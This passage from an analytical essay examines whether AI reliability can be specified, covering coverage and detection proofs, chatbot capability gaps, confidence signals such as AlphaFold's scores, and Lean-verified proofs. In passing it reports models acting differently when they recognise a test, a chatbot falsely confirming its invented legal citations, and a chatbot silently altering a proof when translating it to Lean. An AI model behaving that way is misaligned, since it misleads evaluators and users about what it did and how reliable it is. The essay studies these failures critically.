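Suppose again that cases are points on a line, and that the familiar cases seen so far have the values 1.2, 2.0, 2.9 and 4.1. The learner can't tell whether 3.5 is familiar, because the space between 2.9 and 4.1 may be an accident of the sample or may contain unfamiliar cases. More data will narrow the spaces, but some will always remain. If unfamiliar cases are assumed to be always more than one unit away from any familiar case, the learner can accept everything within one unit of a case it has seen, including 3.5. It will never accept an unfamiliar case, and with more data it will accept nearly all the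 familiar ones. Garov and Chaudhuri proved that detection is learnable under an assumption of this kind.

They suggest that detectors do reasonably well in practice because real data often have such convenient properties. Fang and colleagues similarly find that detection is learnable for images when the unfamiliar ones clearly differ in content and style. A hospital could probably build a detector that notices a photograph of a shoe. But it needs to worry about the patient whose rare cancer looks almost exactly like a common mole, and the assumption of a clear difference fails in her case.

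So the proofs give reason to doubt that software could establish, for every system, that the present case lies in its domain. They matter less where the specification uses terms that people can check without a detector, as when a nurse asks a patient whether she is pregnant before using the eye-screening device.

### Equal in the test, different in use

A test score can also fail to show where a model's reliability ends because models that do equally well in testing can behave differently in use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this problem, which Duede also raised, *underspecification*.

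In the disinfectant example, one technician puts the cut-off at 3.1% and another at 4.9%. Both rules fit all the trials, and they will do equally well on any new test that avoids the gap. If a hospital then dilutes the disinfectant to 4%, one technician will say that the bacteria die and the other that they survive. A neural network has many such gaps, and nobody has mapped them. Training usually starts from random numbers, so running it twice on the same data can produce two models that fill the gaps differently.

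Unlike the results on coverage and detection, this finding is about models from 2020 and earlier, and nobody has proved that it holds for every later model. More varied training data should leave fewer gaps. But the makers of a new model have to show that it has fewer gaps, and they can't do that with its score on the old kind of test.

Underspecification makes the domain requirement harder to meet, though not impossible, because a specification describes one particular model, not the method that produced it. If the makers retrain the skin classifier on the same photographs and get the same 95%, the doctor's old figures for typical and atypical patients may no longer be true. Her hospital can find out by running both versions on the same few hundred of its own biopsied patients and checking the cases where they disagree.

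## Can the reliable domain of a general-purpose chatbot be stated?

The skin classifier is unevenly reliable, but it has a known purpose, so its makers can collect photographs of skin and count its mistakes. A chatbot will answer a question about a rash, translate a contract, or plan a birthday party. Nobody can collect a representative sample of everything people will ask it, because its makers never defined the range of questions it is meant to answer.

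In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) explain that the cases a chatbot faces depend on what users decide to ask, which depends partly on what they think it can do. A model built only to judge whether a piece of text is favourable will mostly receive texts suited to that task, so a test set of such texts shows roughly how well it will do. A business owner who wants a chatbot to answer her clients' emails has no such test set, and nobody could build one for every job a chatbot might do.

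A more capable model can be less reliable in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user who tries the first model soon learns to give it only arithmetic, and it gets every question right. When she sees the second solve hard calculus problems, she concludes that it can do all of mathematics and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question. It gets a third of them wrong. Vafa and colleagues prove that if one model can do everything another can, and neither is always right or always wrong, some pattern of use will produce this reversal.

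### Questions that look alike

The user's mistake is natural because her inference works for people. Anyone who can do multivariable calculus has already learned single-variable calculus, so an employer doesn't need to check. A language model learns from an enormous body of text without following that order, and its success can depend on how common similar text was in its training data or on how the user words the question.

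*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) describes models that could add 50-digit numbers but might fail at "Add 3913 and 92". The same model might succeed if the user typed "3913 + 92 =" instead. Vafa and colleagues found similar gaps in Llama-2, a 2023 model. It calculated an economic quantity correctly but failed at a line of basic arithmetic. It also correctly tracked which footballer was playing in which position, then got a nearly identical question wrong.

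In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) argues that a source can be very likely to be right and still fail the safety condition that Vandenburgh sets for knowledge. He imagines a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump. A chatbot's correct answer to a sum seems similarly fragile if rewording the question would have made the answer wrong. Pritchard concludes that trusting generative AI is not a route to knowledge. This conclusion seems too sweeping, since a model may name the capital of France correctly however anyone asks. But a user who wants to rely on the safe answers has to know which kinds of question produce them.

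### Consultants on both sides of the frontier

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested whether professionals can tell where a chatbot is reliable. Their paper first circulated in September 2023 and was published in *Organization Science* in March 2026 (Harvard Business School, *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work*, 2026). They recruited 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, measured each one's initial performance, and randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

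In one of the two kinds of assignment, consultants developed a new product and planned how to bring it to market. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the subtasks, worked about 25% faster, and produced work that human graders rated about 32% higher. Consultants in the lower half at the start improved by 31%, compared with 11% for the upper half.

The other assignment was a brand strategy case, in which consultants had to reconcile figures in a spreadsheet with subtle clues in interview notes. Without AI, 84.5% of them reached the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those using GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also had the introduction to prompts. GPT-4 handled the figures properly but missed a crucial point in the interviews, and the consultants tended to follow its answer. The introduction may have made people more confident without teaching them where GPT-4 goes wrong, though the experiment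 can't confirm this.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary between tasks AI can do well and tasks it can't a "jagged technological frontier", because tasks that seem equally hard to people can fall on opposite sides of it. Fluent writing makes the boundary even harder to see. Karnatak and colleagues point to research showing that people may treat fluent, confident wording as a sign of credibility even when it is unrelated to accuracy.

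The experiment had only one case outside the frontier, so it doesn't show how often a firm's consultants will meet such cases. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a current one might well find the clue in the interviews. If it did, a consultant who had learned from the experiment not to trust AI with interview notes would be working from an outdated specification and would have to find the boundary again.

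### A search for safely easy questions

Someone who can't tell where a chatbot stops being reliable might still stay well within its reliable range by asking only easy questions. Zhou and colleagues looked for such a safe range in 32 GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models from 2020 to 2023. They tested the models on sums, anagrams, questions about cities and science, and practical tasks such as extracting the domain from an email address.

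For each kind of question, the researchers chose a measure that matched people's expectations of difficulty, such as the number of carried digits in a sum. They converted it to a scale from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to fail. Unscrambling "efe" into a word, for example, scored 18. They also put the questions in 15 different wordings, in case a failure was due to one particular phrasing.

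The models did worse on questions that people find harder, so people's sense of difficulty was a useful guide. But the models also failed some of the easiest questions, and no LLaMA model got even 60% of the easiest questions right. GPT-4 came closest to having a safe range, with almost perfect results on science questions up to medium difficulty. On the other kinds of question, it improved on its predecessor mainly at the harder ones.

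A model could also be safe if it declined questions that were too hard for it. The early models often produced text that didn't answer the question, so users at least had some warning. The later models nearly always gave a plausible answer, so they gave more right answers but also more wrong ones. They also didn't decline much more often as the questions got harder.

People did not reliably catch these errors. In a second study, participants judged whether the models' answers were right, and they missed too many errors except on easy sums and a wider range of anagrams. Anagrams are simple to check (it is easy to see that "fee" uses the letters of "efe"). Most participants were not experts, and a chemist would presumably catch more mistakes in chemistry.

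These models are now outdated, and the study left out models that use sophisticated reasoning techniques or pass work to other tools. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures by newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. These examples show that the newer models sometimes fail at easy questions, but not how often.

The models of 2026 are far more capable, and short sums are no longer a fair example of their weaknesses. But their scores on hard tests don't show whether they have a safe range. By the arithmetic used for Waymo's construction zones, a model would have to answer about 3,000 random easy questions without a mistake to show that it errs on fewer than one in 1,000. Testers would also have to decide what counts as easy. How hard people find a question may be the wrong measure, since language models process text in chunks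 that often contain several letters, which makes anagrams awkward for them in a way they aren't for people.

### What people infer from one answer

Most people learn what a chatbot can do by trying it. Vafa and colleagues studied how people generalise from the answers they see. They asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their minds, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to change them.

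They then trained a small language model to imitate these judgements, and compared its predictions with the actual answers of eight chatbots and similar models. A model scored well if people were predicted to trust its right answers and doubt its wrong ones. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. When wrong answers counted 99 times as heavily, as they would for a user who relies on a model only when she is at least 99% sure it is right, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, while Alpaca, a small and much weaker model, scored 0.392. People who had seen GPT-4 succeed once tended to expect too much of it elsewhere.

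The evidence for this striking conclusion is rather thin. The scores for the cautious user are close together and are based on 500 pairs of questions. They also describe someone who has seen one answer, whereas a regular user sees hundreds and may learn from the failures. But the calculus example doesn't depend on these numbers, and it is enough to show that a user can end up worse off by switching to a more capable model if she misjudges its limits.

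### Describing the domain by the length of the task

Researchers have tried to describe what a general-purpose model can do. The simplest description comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. In 2025 it compared how long skilled people took to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, with how often models completed them. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes in half of its attempts. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, this was about 50 minutes. METR found that the best models' horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, and later models can do much longer tasks.

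A model with a horizon of ten hours fails at half of the tasks that take a person ten hours, so its competence domain for most purposes is much smaller than the horizon suggests. METR fits a curve on which shortening the task by a given factor always multiplies the odds of success by the same amount. Suppose a model completes half of ten-hour tasks and 80% of two-hour tasks. Cutting the length to a fifth has raised the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, so cutting it to a fifth again, to 24 minutes, raises them to 16:1, or 94%. The model would reach 98.5% on tasks of about five minutes.

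The curve also gives every task of the same length the same chance of success. A model that completes 80% of two-hour tasks might complete all the programming and none of the design work. A user with a particular two-hour task can't tell from the horizon whether it is the kind the model completes, and the business owner can learn little about her emails from figures on software tasks.

### Rating what a question demands

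Some of the researchers who looked for safely easy questions have since tried describing questions in more detail. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate each question on 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. In a well-known puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. This might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model rates the questions using written descriptions that people can also apply.

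Zhou and colleagues used 16,108 questions and 15 models. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands on them are 0, 4, 1 and 0. One can predict that the model will fail, and explain that the demand on the second scale exceeds its ability. Such a profile of abilities is much closer to a specification than the averages in a system card, because someone can state it and apply it to a new question.

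Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict whether a model would answer a given question correctly, using the ratings and each model's record of right and wrong answers. They scored the program by the area under the curve, which is the chance that it ranks a question the model gets right above one the model gets wrong. For comparison, they trained another language model to predict correct answers directly from the question's text.

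| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Language model reading the text | Average accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The ratings have the clearest advantage on unfamiliar benchmarks, where a specification is most useful. A third program, which used only a simple summary of the words in each question, scored 0.48 there, slightly worse than guessing. So questions with similar wording can differ in how hard they are for a model.

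The predicted chances of success were also close to the actual success rates, with an average error of about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks. A firm with 1,000 new questions could therefore forecast fairly well how many a model would get right. Predicting which ones it would get right is much harder, especially for the stronger models. For o1, a 2024 model that reasons before it answers, the area under the curve fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks.

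By a rough calculation, that drop greatly reduces the share of answers a user can keep at a given accuracy. The o1 model answered 84% of the questions correctly. The calculation assumes that the program's scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for the questions o1 gets right and one for those it gets wrong. A user who wants 95% of the answers she keeps to be right could then keep about two thirds of them on familiar tasks, but only about a fifth on new benchmarks. If she wants 99%, those shares fall to about a fifth and roughly one in 1,000.

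Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to gaps in their data. Their 63 tasks don't cover all the combinations of demands, and few of the questions are too hard for the best models. They expect that with better coverage, predictions for new tasks would be as good as those for familiar ones. They may be right, but the number of combinations grows quickly across 18 scales, as it did across the skin classifier's twenty conditions.

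### How much is left at high accuracy

*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) directly measures how many questions a user could keep after discarding those a chatbot is predicted to get wrong. The paper explains the purpose by comparing two self-driving systems. One always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night. The other does better on average but fails at random. The first is safer because a person can take over at night.

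Pacchiardi and colleagues paired each of 41 language models with 12 simple predictors of whether the model would answer a question correctly. The predictors used only the question, not the model's answer or any confidence it expressed. Most pairings did little better than guessing, and the best had an area under the curve of about 0.7. People may not do much better. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which people trying to predict GPT-4's success only marginally beat random guessing.

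For each pair, Pacchiardi and colleagues found the largest share of questions a user could keep while holding the model's accuracy on them at a chosen level. The best model got 75% of all the questions right, and several pairs kept a good share of them at 80% accuracy. The share dropped sharply at 90% and was close to zero for every pair above 95%. It was smaller still when they tried the predictors on a different collection of questions. They deliberately used basic predictors as a starting point for others to beat, so the results don't set a limit on what is possible. But the results do show that a high average does little to help a user who can tolerate only a few errors.

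A user could test a good predictor and apply it to new questions, but she might be unable to state the chatbot's reliable domain except as "the questions that the predictor accepts". Whether that counts as a specification depends on its purpose. It would be enough for deciding when to use the chatbot, but it wouldn't help her notice that a new kind of question had made the predictor itself unreliable. The demand ratings might help with that, because they show which combinations of demands nobody has tested.

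All these methods use a model's behaviour in tests to predict its behaviour in use. The prediction is less reliable if models behave differently when they recognise a test, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that they had become more likely to do so.

The business owner may not need to know everything the chatbot can do. She can decide to use it only for routine emails from existing clients, draw 300 of last year's at random, and have someone who knows the business check the chatbot's replies. If none contains a serious mistake, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of replies to such emails would contain one. *Scales++* (2025) uses demand ratings to choose small sets of test questions, which could make broader checks less work. By limiting how she uses the chatbot, she has fixed the range of cases, which its makers couldn't do. But she also has to keep it within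 that range. If a client adds a question about tax to a routine email, the chatbot will still reply fluently, even though her check didn't cover such questions.

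## Can a system tell its users which of its answers to trust?

A client of the business owner might slip a question about tax into a routine email, and the chatbot would answer it as fluently as everything else. She would be better off if each reply came with a sign of how likely it was to be right. Many systems can produce one, as a number or as a phrase such as "I'm not sure". This signal could replace a specification, because users don't need to know in advance where the system is reliable if it marks the reliable answers as they come up.

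### Calibration and ranking

Suppose the skin classifier prints a confidence figure beside each diagnosis. The figures are *calibrated* if 98% of the answers marked 98% are right, 68% of those marked 68% are right, and so on. A classifier that printed 98% for every typical patient and 68% for every atypical one would be calibrated. The doctor would know how far to trust each diagnosis, even if she didn't know there were two kinds of patient.

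A classifier that printed 95% every time would be calibrated too, since it is right 95% of the time. But that would only repeat the brochure figure, which doesn't help her find the 5% of answers that are wrong. A useful signal must also rank right answers above wrong ones, which is measured by the area under the curve. With ties counted as half, this area is 0.5 for the classifier that always prints 95%, and about 0.78 for the one that prints 98% or 68%.

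A signal can also rank answers well and be badly calibrated. If the classifier printed 60% for typical patients and 50% for atypical ones, the area under the curve would still be 0.78, but the figures would be 36 points too low on average (0.9 × 38 + 0.1 × 18). This is fairly easy to fix, because anyone with enough test cases can work out that answers marked 60% are right 98% of the time. Relabelling could not make a constant 95% informative, because every patient would still get the same figure.

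### AlphaFold's confidence score

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, produces one of the most thoroughly tested confidence scores in AI. The score, called pLDDT, runs from 0 to 100 for each residue (each amino acid in the chain) and estimates how well the prediction would match a structure found by experiment. To measure the match, researchers check the distances between atoms that are close together in the real protein. They work out what share of these distances the prediction gets right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), then average the four shares. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* explains that AlphaFold's makers trained a separate part of the network to estimate this average, using proteins whose structures were known.

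The score isn't a probability of being right, but people can check it in much the same way. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, compared the estimated and true scores for 10,215 protein chains kept out of training. On the best-fit line, an estimate of 90 corresponds to a true score of about 89. Individual residues scatter around the line, with a correlation of 0.73. In human proteins, 36% of residues scored above 90. Many low-scoring regions probably have no fixed shape, in which case a low score is appropriate.

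*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) took recently solved proteins and measured how far AlphaFold's position for each residue was from its position in the published structure.

| Confidence score | Median error (ångströms) | Residues more than 2 ångströms off |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 | 33% |
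| Below 70 | 3.5 | 77% |

The score clearly separates better predictions from worse ones, but one in ten of the most confident placements was still badly off. Some of these errors may reflect the flexibility of proteins. When crystallographers solve the same protein from two different kinds of crystal, about 5% of residues differ by more than 2 ångströms. To check the finer details, Terwilliger and colleagues compared the predictions with maps of electron density, which they made from the way crystals scatter X-rays, without consulting the published structures. Among residues scoring at least 70, 7% of the predicted side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the protein's backbone, clearly conflicted with the maps. Side chains that biologists had singled out in their papers were wrong just as often, so a chemist designing a drug to fit one of them can't assume that it was predicted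 more accurately than the rest.

*Fold or flop* points out that pLDDT reflects only local accuracy, which is one reason a high score can accompany a large error. A protein may have two rigid parts joined by a flexible link. If AlphaFold predicts each part perfectly but sets them at the wrong angle, the high scores are justified for nearly every residue, yet half the protein is in the wrong place. AlphaFold has other scores for the overall arrangement, but a user has to know which score bears on her question.

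A newer, more accurate system isn't necessarily better at indicating which of its answers to trust. People commonly generate five candidate structures for a protein and keep the one with the highest confidence score. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (2026) tested this practice on 100 proteins. AlphaFold 3 was more accurate than AlphaFold 2, but neither version's confidence scores reliably identified the best candidate. This is a hard test, since five candidates for one protein may differ very little. *Folding the unfoldable 2* (2026) tested spurious sequences, which don't belong to real proteins. For those of up to 50 amino acids, the average confidence score was 71 with AlphaFold 2 and 81 with AlphaFold 3. The newer system would therefore more often mislead a biologist who took a high score as evidence of a real protein.

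### Why chatbots guess

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so its makers can see how probable it considers each answer to a multiple-choice question. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's measurements of these probabilities for GPT-4. The probabilities were well calibrated after the first stage of training, in which the model learned to predict text, and less so after reinforcement learning.

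Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the confident error that survives training to the way developers score models. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a model with a 20% chance of being right expects 0.2 points from guessing and none from declining. Under this scoring, declining is never the best choice. Of ten well-known benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at most. Developers who choose models by their scores will therefore tend to choose ones that guess.

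Their remedy is to state in the question how sure the model must be before it answers. If the required confidence is t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, which comes to 3 points when t is 75%. The expected scores for answering are then

60% sure: 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

80% sure: 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2

Declining scores zero, so the model should decline when it is 60% sure and answer when it is 80% sure.

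In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried such instructions on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 short factual questions. The models declined more often when the penalty for errors was larger, but not nearly often enough. With a penalty equivalent to 3 points, all four would have scored higher by declining every question, which means fewer than three quarters of the answers they gave were right.

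They also tried asking each question twice and declining to answer when the two answers differed. When the question included no scoring rule, this cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% of the questions to 9%, and its right answers from 71% to 61%. Most people would accept that trade for medical advice, but the safer system would score ten points lower on a leaderboard that counts only right answers.

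Scoring is a good explanation of why models guess when they are unsure, but models also make some errors when they are certain, and developers would miss these if they only withheld answers with low internal confidence. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) collected questions that a model answered correctly in repeated trials. When they asked the questions again in a slightly different setting, such as after a child's request for help with a school project, the model sometimes answered wrongly. The researchers measured its certainty in three ways, including the probability of the answer's first word or part of a word, and the variety of meanings among repeated answers. Even at the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, between 10% and 40% of these errors counted as certain.

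The models were small ones from 2024, and the researchers chose the settings because they produced errors, so the percentages don't carry over to today's chatbots. But many questions produced confident mistakes in both settings, far more than chance would explain, so asking such a model again may produce the same mistake.

### What reaches the user

A model's internal confidence, however accurate, helps users only if they can see it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' internal confidence with people's confidence in the models' answers. The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer, usually with an explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

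| Model | Area under the curve, model's confidence | Area under the curve, readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The 122 participants who read the models' ordinary explanations did only slightly better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own probabilities separated the two fairly well. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also greatly overestimated how often the models were right. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models' accuracy was only 50% to 63%. People who expected a chatbot's usual performance would have been too confident, but that wouldn't explain why they were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

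The other participants saw reworded answers, which varied in length and began with phrases from "I am not sure" to "I am sure". People adjusted their confidence to the phrases. They also trusted longer explanations more, though these didn't help them spot errors. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at the cases in which the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, presumably because someone who learns that an answer is doubtful still has to find the right one.

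### Must the system communicate its limits?

Karnatak and colleagues hold that relying on generative AI in professional work is warranted only if the system communicates the limits of its competence. They call this condition *epistemic humility*. They also require that the system let users inspect and challenge the grounds for an answer, and that it not discount what particular people or communities know. A system can't make up for failing one of these three conditions by doing well on another.

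To count as humble, a system has to help the user see that a particular answer is uncertain or outside its scope, and what to do about it. A general warning that it makes mistakes isn't enough. The system must also do this when she asks again. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers filed a document citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked ChatGPT whether the decisions were real, it answered that they were. Karnatak and colleagues count this as a second failure, which a test of first answers alone would miss.

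Users can also misread an assistant's refusal to answer. AVA is an assistant that answers policy questions from a collection of reports. When the collection held about 50 reports, AVA declined 40% to 70% of questions, and users concluded that it wasn't much good. Once the collection held more than 4,000, AVA declined fewer than 10%, and users began to take a refusal as a sign that the evidence was lacking.

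This makes humility desirable, but it doesn't seem necessary for warrant. Suppose the business owner has checked 300 random replies to routine emails and found no serious mistakes, and an employee now sorts the incoming emails so that the chatbot receives only routine ones. She has good grounds for relying on its replies, even if it never expresses doubt. Karnatak and colleagues could answer that the assessment should include the employee, since they apply the conditions to a deployment as a whole. But then their condition requires only that somebody or something in the deployment keep track of the limits, which is close to the domain requirement. The model itself has to communicate its limits only when the user has no other way of finding them, which is true of most people who ask a chatbot a question at home.

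### Who checks the signal?

A system's confidence figure is another of its outputs and can be wrong like any other. If the doctor needs grounds for believing the diagnosis "benign", she seems to need grounds for believing the "98%" beside it too. A second figure for the reliability of the first would raise the same question.

The regress is a real problem when a user's only evidence that a signal is reliable comes from the system itself. The lawyer who asked ChatGPT to confirm its own citations was in this position, much like Roxanne, who checked her petrol gauge by reading it. Karnatak and colleagues call the result *misinformed deference*, in which a careful user pays attention to a signal that doesn't track the truth. She may end up worse off than a careless user, because the signal gives her a reason to stop checking the answer. They cite research showing that models often state high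 confidence, in words or numbers, whether or not the answer is right.

Checking a system's confidence scores against independent evidence avoids the regress of needing a second signal to check the first. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues compared AlphaFold's scores with structures that other people had found by experiment. Crystallographers have to trust their instruments, but their reasons for doing so don't depend on AlphaFold. A hospital could check the skin classifier the same way, by collecting biopsy results from a few thousand patients and counting how often the answers marked 98% were right.

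A signal is validated only for certain cases and a certain question, so users still need to know where the signal is reliable, instead of where the answers are. AlphaFold's developers tested pLDDT on real proteins as a measure of local accuracy. Their results don't support using it to tell real proteins from spurious ones or to judge the angle between two parts of a protein.

A confidence score can make the requirement much easier to meet, because the score may be reliable across a wide range of cases where the answers are not. AlphaFold's accuracy varies enormously from one stretch of protein to the next, and a biologist would struggle to describe where it is good. She doesn't have to, as long as a given confidence score indicates the same accuracy in every stretch. A confidence score can also reduce the amount of testing needed. Testing the skin classifier on 300 patients in each of ten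 confidence bands would take 3,000 tests, compared with 315 million for every combination of twenty conditions, and would show the success rate in each band to within about six percentage points at worst.

Checking the confidence signal takes less work, but it gives the hospital another set of averages. Answers marked 90% could be right 90% of the time overall and still be mostly wrong for some rare group of patients. The hospital can check the signal separately for any group it thinks of, but Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro's hidden subsets can go unnoticed within a confidence band as easily as within an overall score. Whether such an average is good enough depends on how finely reliability must be specified for trust to be warranted, as it did for the brochure figure.

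For a chatbot, the harder part is finding cases to test the signal on, because there is no equivalent of the store of solved proteins for everything people might ask. A new version of the model may also need testing again. A user with a specific job for the chatbot can still test it on that job. The business owner could tell it to pass on any email that isn't routine, then add an unusual question to each of 300 old emails and count how many it passes on. If it passes on all 300, she can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1% of questions like those. However, she has to make up the questions herself, and her clients may ask different ones.

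## When is trust justified without a known domain?

If the business owner can check each of the chatbot's replies, she doesn't have to predict which emails it will get wrong. When it adds up a client's invoice, she can add up the figures herself, so it doesn't matter whether the chatbot is good at addition. The domain requirement looks too strong here, because she can be warranted in believing the total even though nobody has specified where the chatbot is reliable. People also rely on forecasters with good records, on laboratories that catch their own mistakes, and on doctors whose limits nobody has mapped. In these cases they may have no specification, or they may be using a simpler one.

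### A proof that a computer can check

Mathematics provides the clearest example. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns polynomials in many yes-or-no variables whose values stay between 0 and 1. Roughly, the conjecture is that if such a polynomial has a low degree and its value varies appreciably, then changing some single variable must change the value appreciably. It follows that a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model had a complete proof on the third day of its run, and the proof checker Lean accepted it.

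Scott Aaronson, one of the two computer scientists who posed the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, hadn't yet understood the AI's proof when he wrote about it. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he believed the proof because Lean had certified it and human experts had gone through it. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small part of it, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps.

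Aaronson didn't need to know which theorems the model can prove. Suppose only one in 1,000 of its attempted proofs is correct, and the checker wrongly accepts one faulty proof in a million. Out of a million attempts, the checker will accept the 1,000 correct proofs and about one faulty one, so 99.9% of the accepted proofs are correct. Without a checker, people have to judge a proof by reading it, and they make mistakes too. In 2019 two mathematicians posted a 19-page proof of the same conjecture. Aaronson wrote in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* that it looked "very approachable and clear", but it turned out to be wrong.

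Somebody still has to know that the statement Lean checked is the one people care about. The Xena blog's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. It is easy to leave out "positive" when writing this in Lean, which counts 0 as a natural number, and the resulting statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That slip is harmless in one way, because nobody can prove a false statement if the checker works. A slip that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally added the condition that c is smaller than a, then aⁿ alone would exceed cⁿ, and Lean would accept a very short proof of a trivial statement.

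Checking the statement can be a lot of work. The Lean version of one famous theorem about finite groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. When OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of these, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. According to Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026), PSI's documentation leaves it to a human reader to confirm that the Lean statement matches the published conjecture. Most people will leave this checking to experts, much as a hospital relies on certifiers.

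A certificate also covers less than readers may assume, because it can confirm a theorem without confirming the written proof. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 when x is 0, whereas the expression is 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result.

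Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's work on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. A mathematician can therefore believe the theorem because of the Lean code, but she shouldn't rely on that code to justify copying an estimate from the paper into her own work.

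The checker can be wrong as well. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. It also passed a week-old version of a second, independently written checker because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after they received the bug report. Lean now comes with four additional checkers, and de Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that one of them has a proof of its own consistency. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, which is somewhat circular, but a bug that let a false proof of this kind through would be unlikely.

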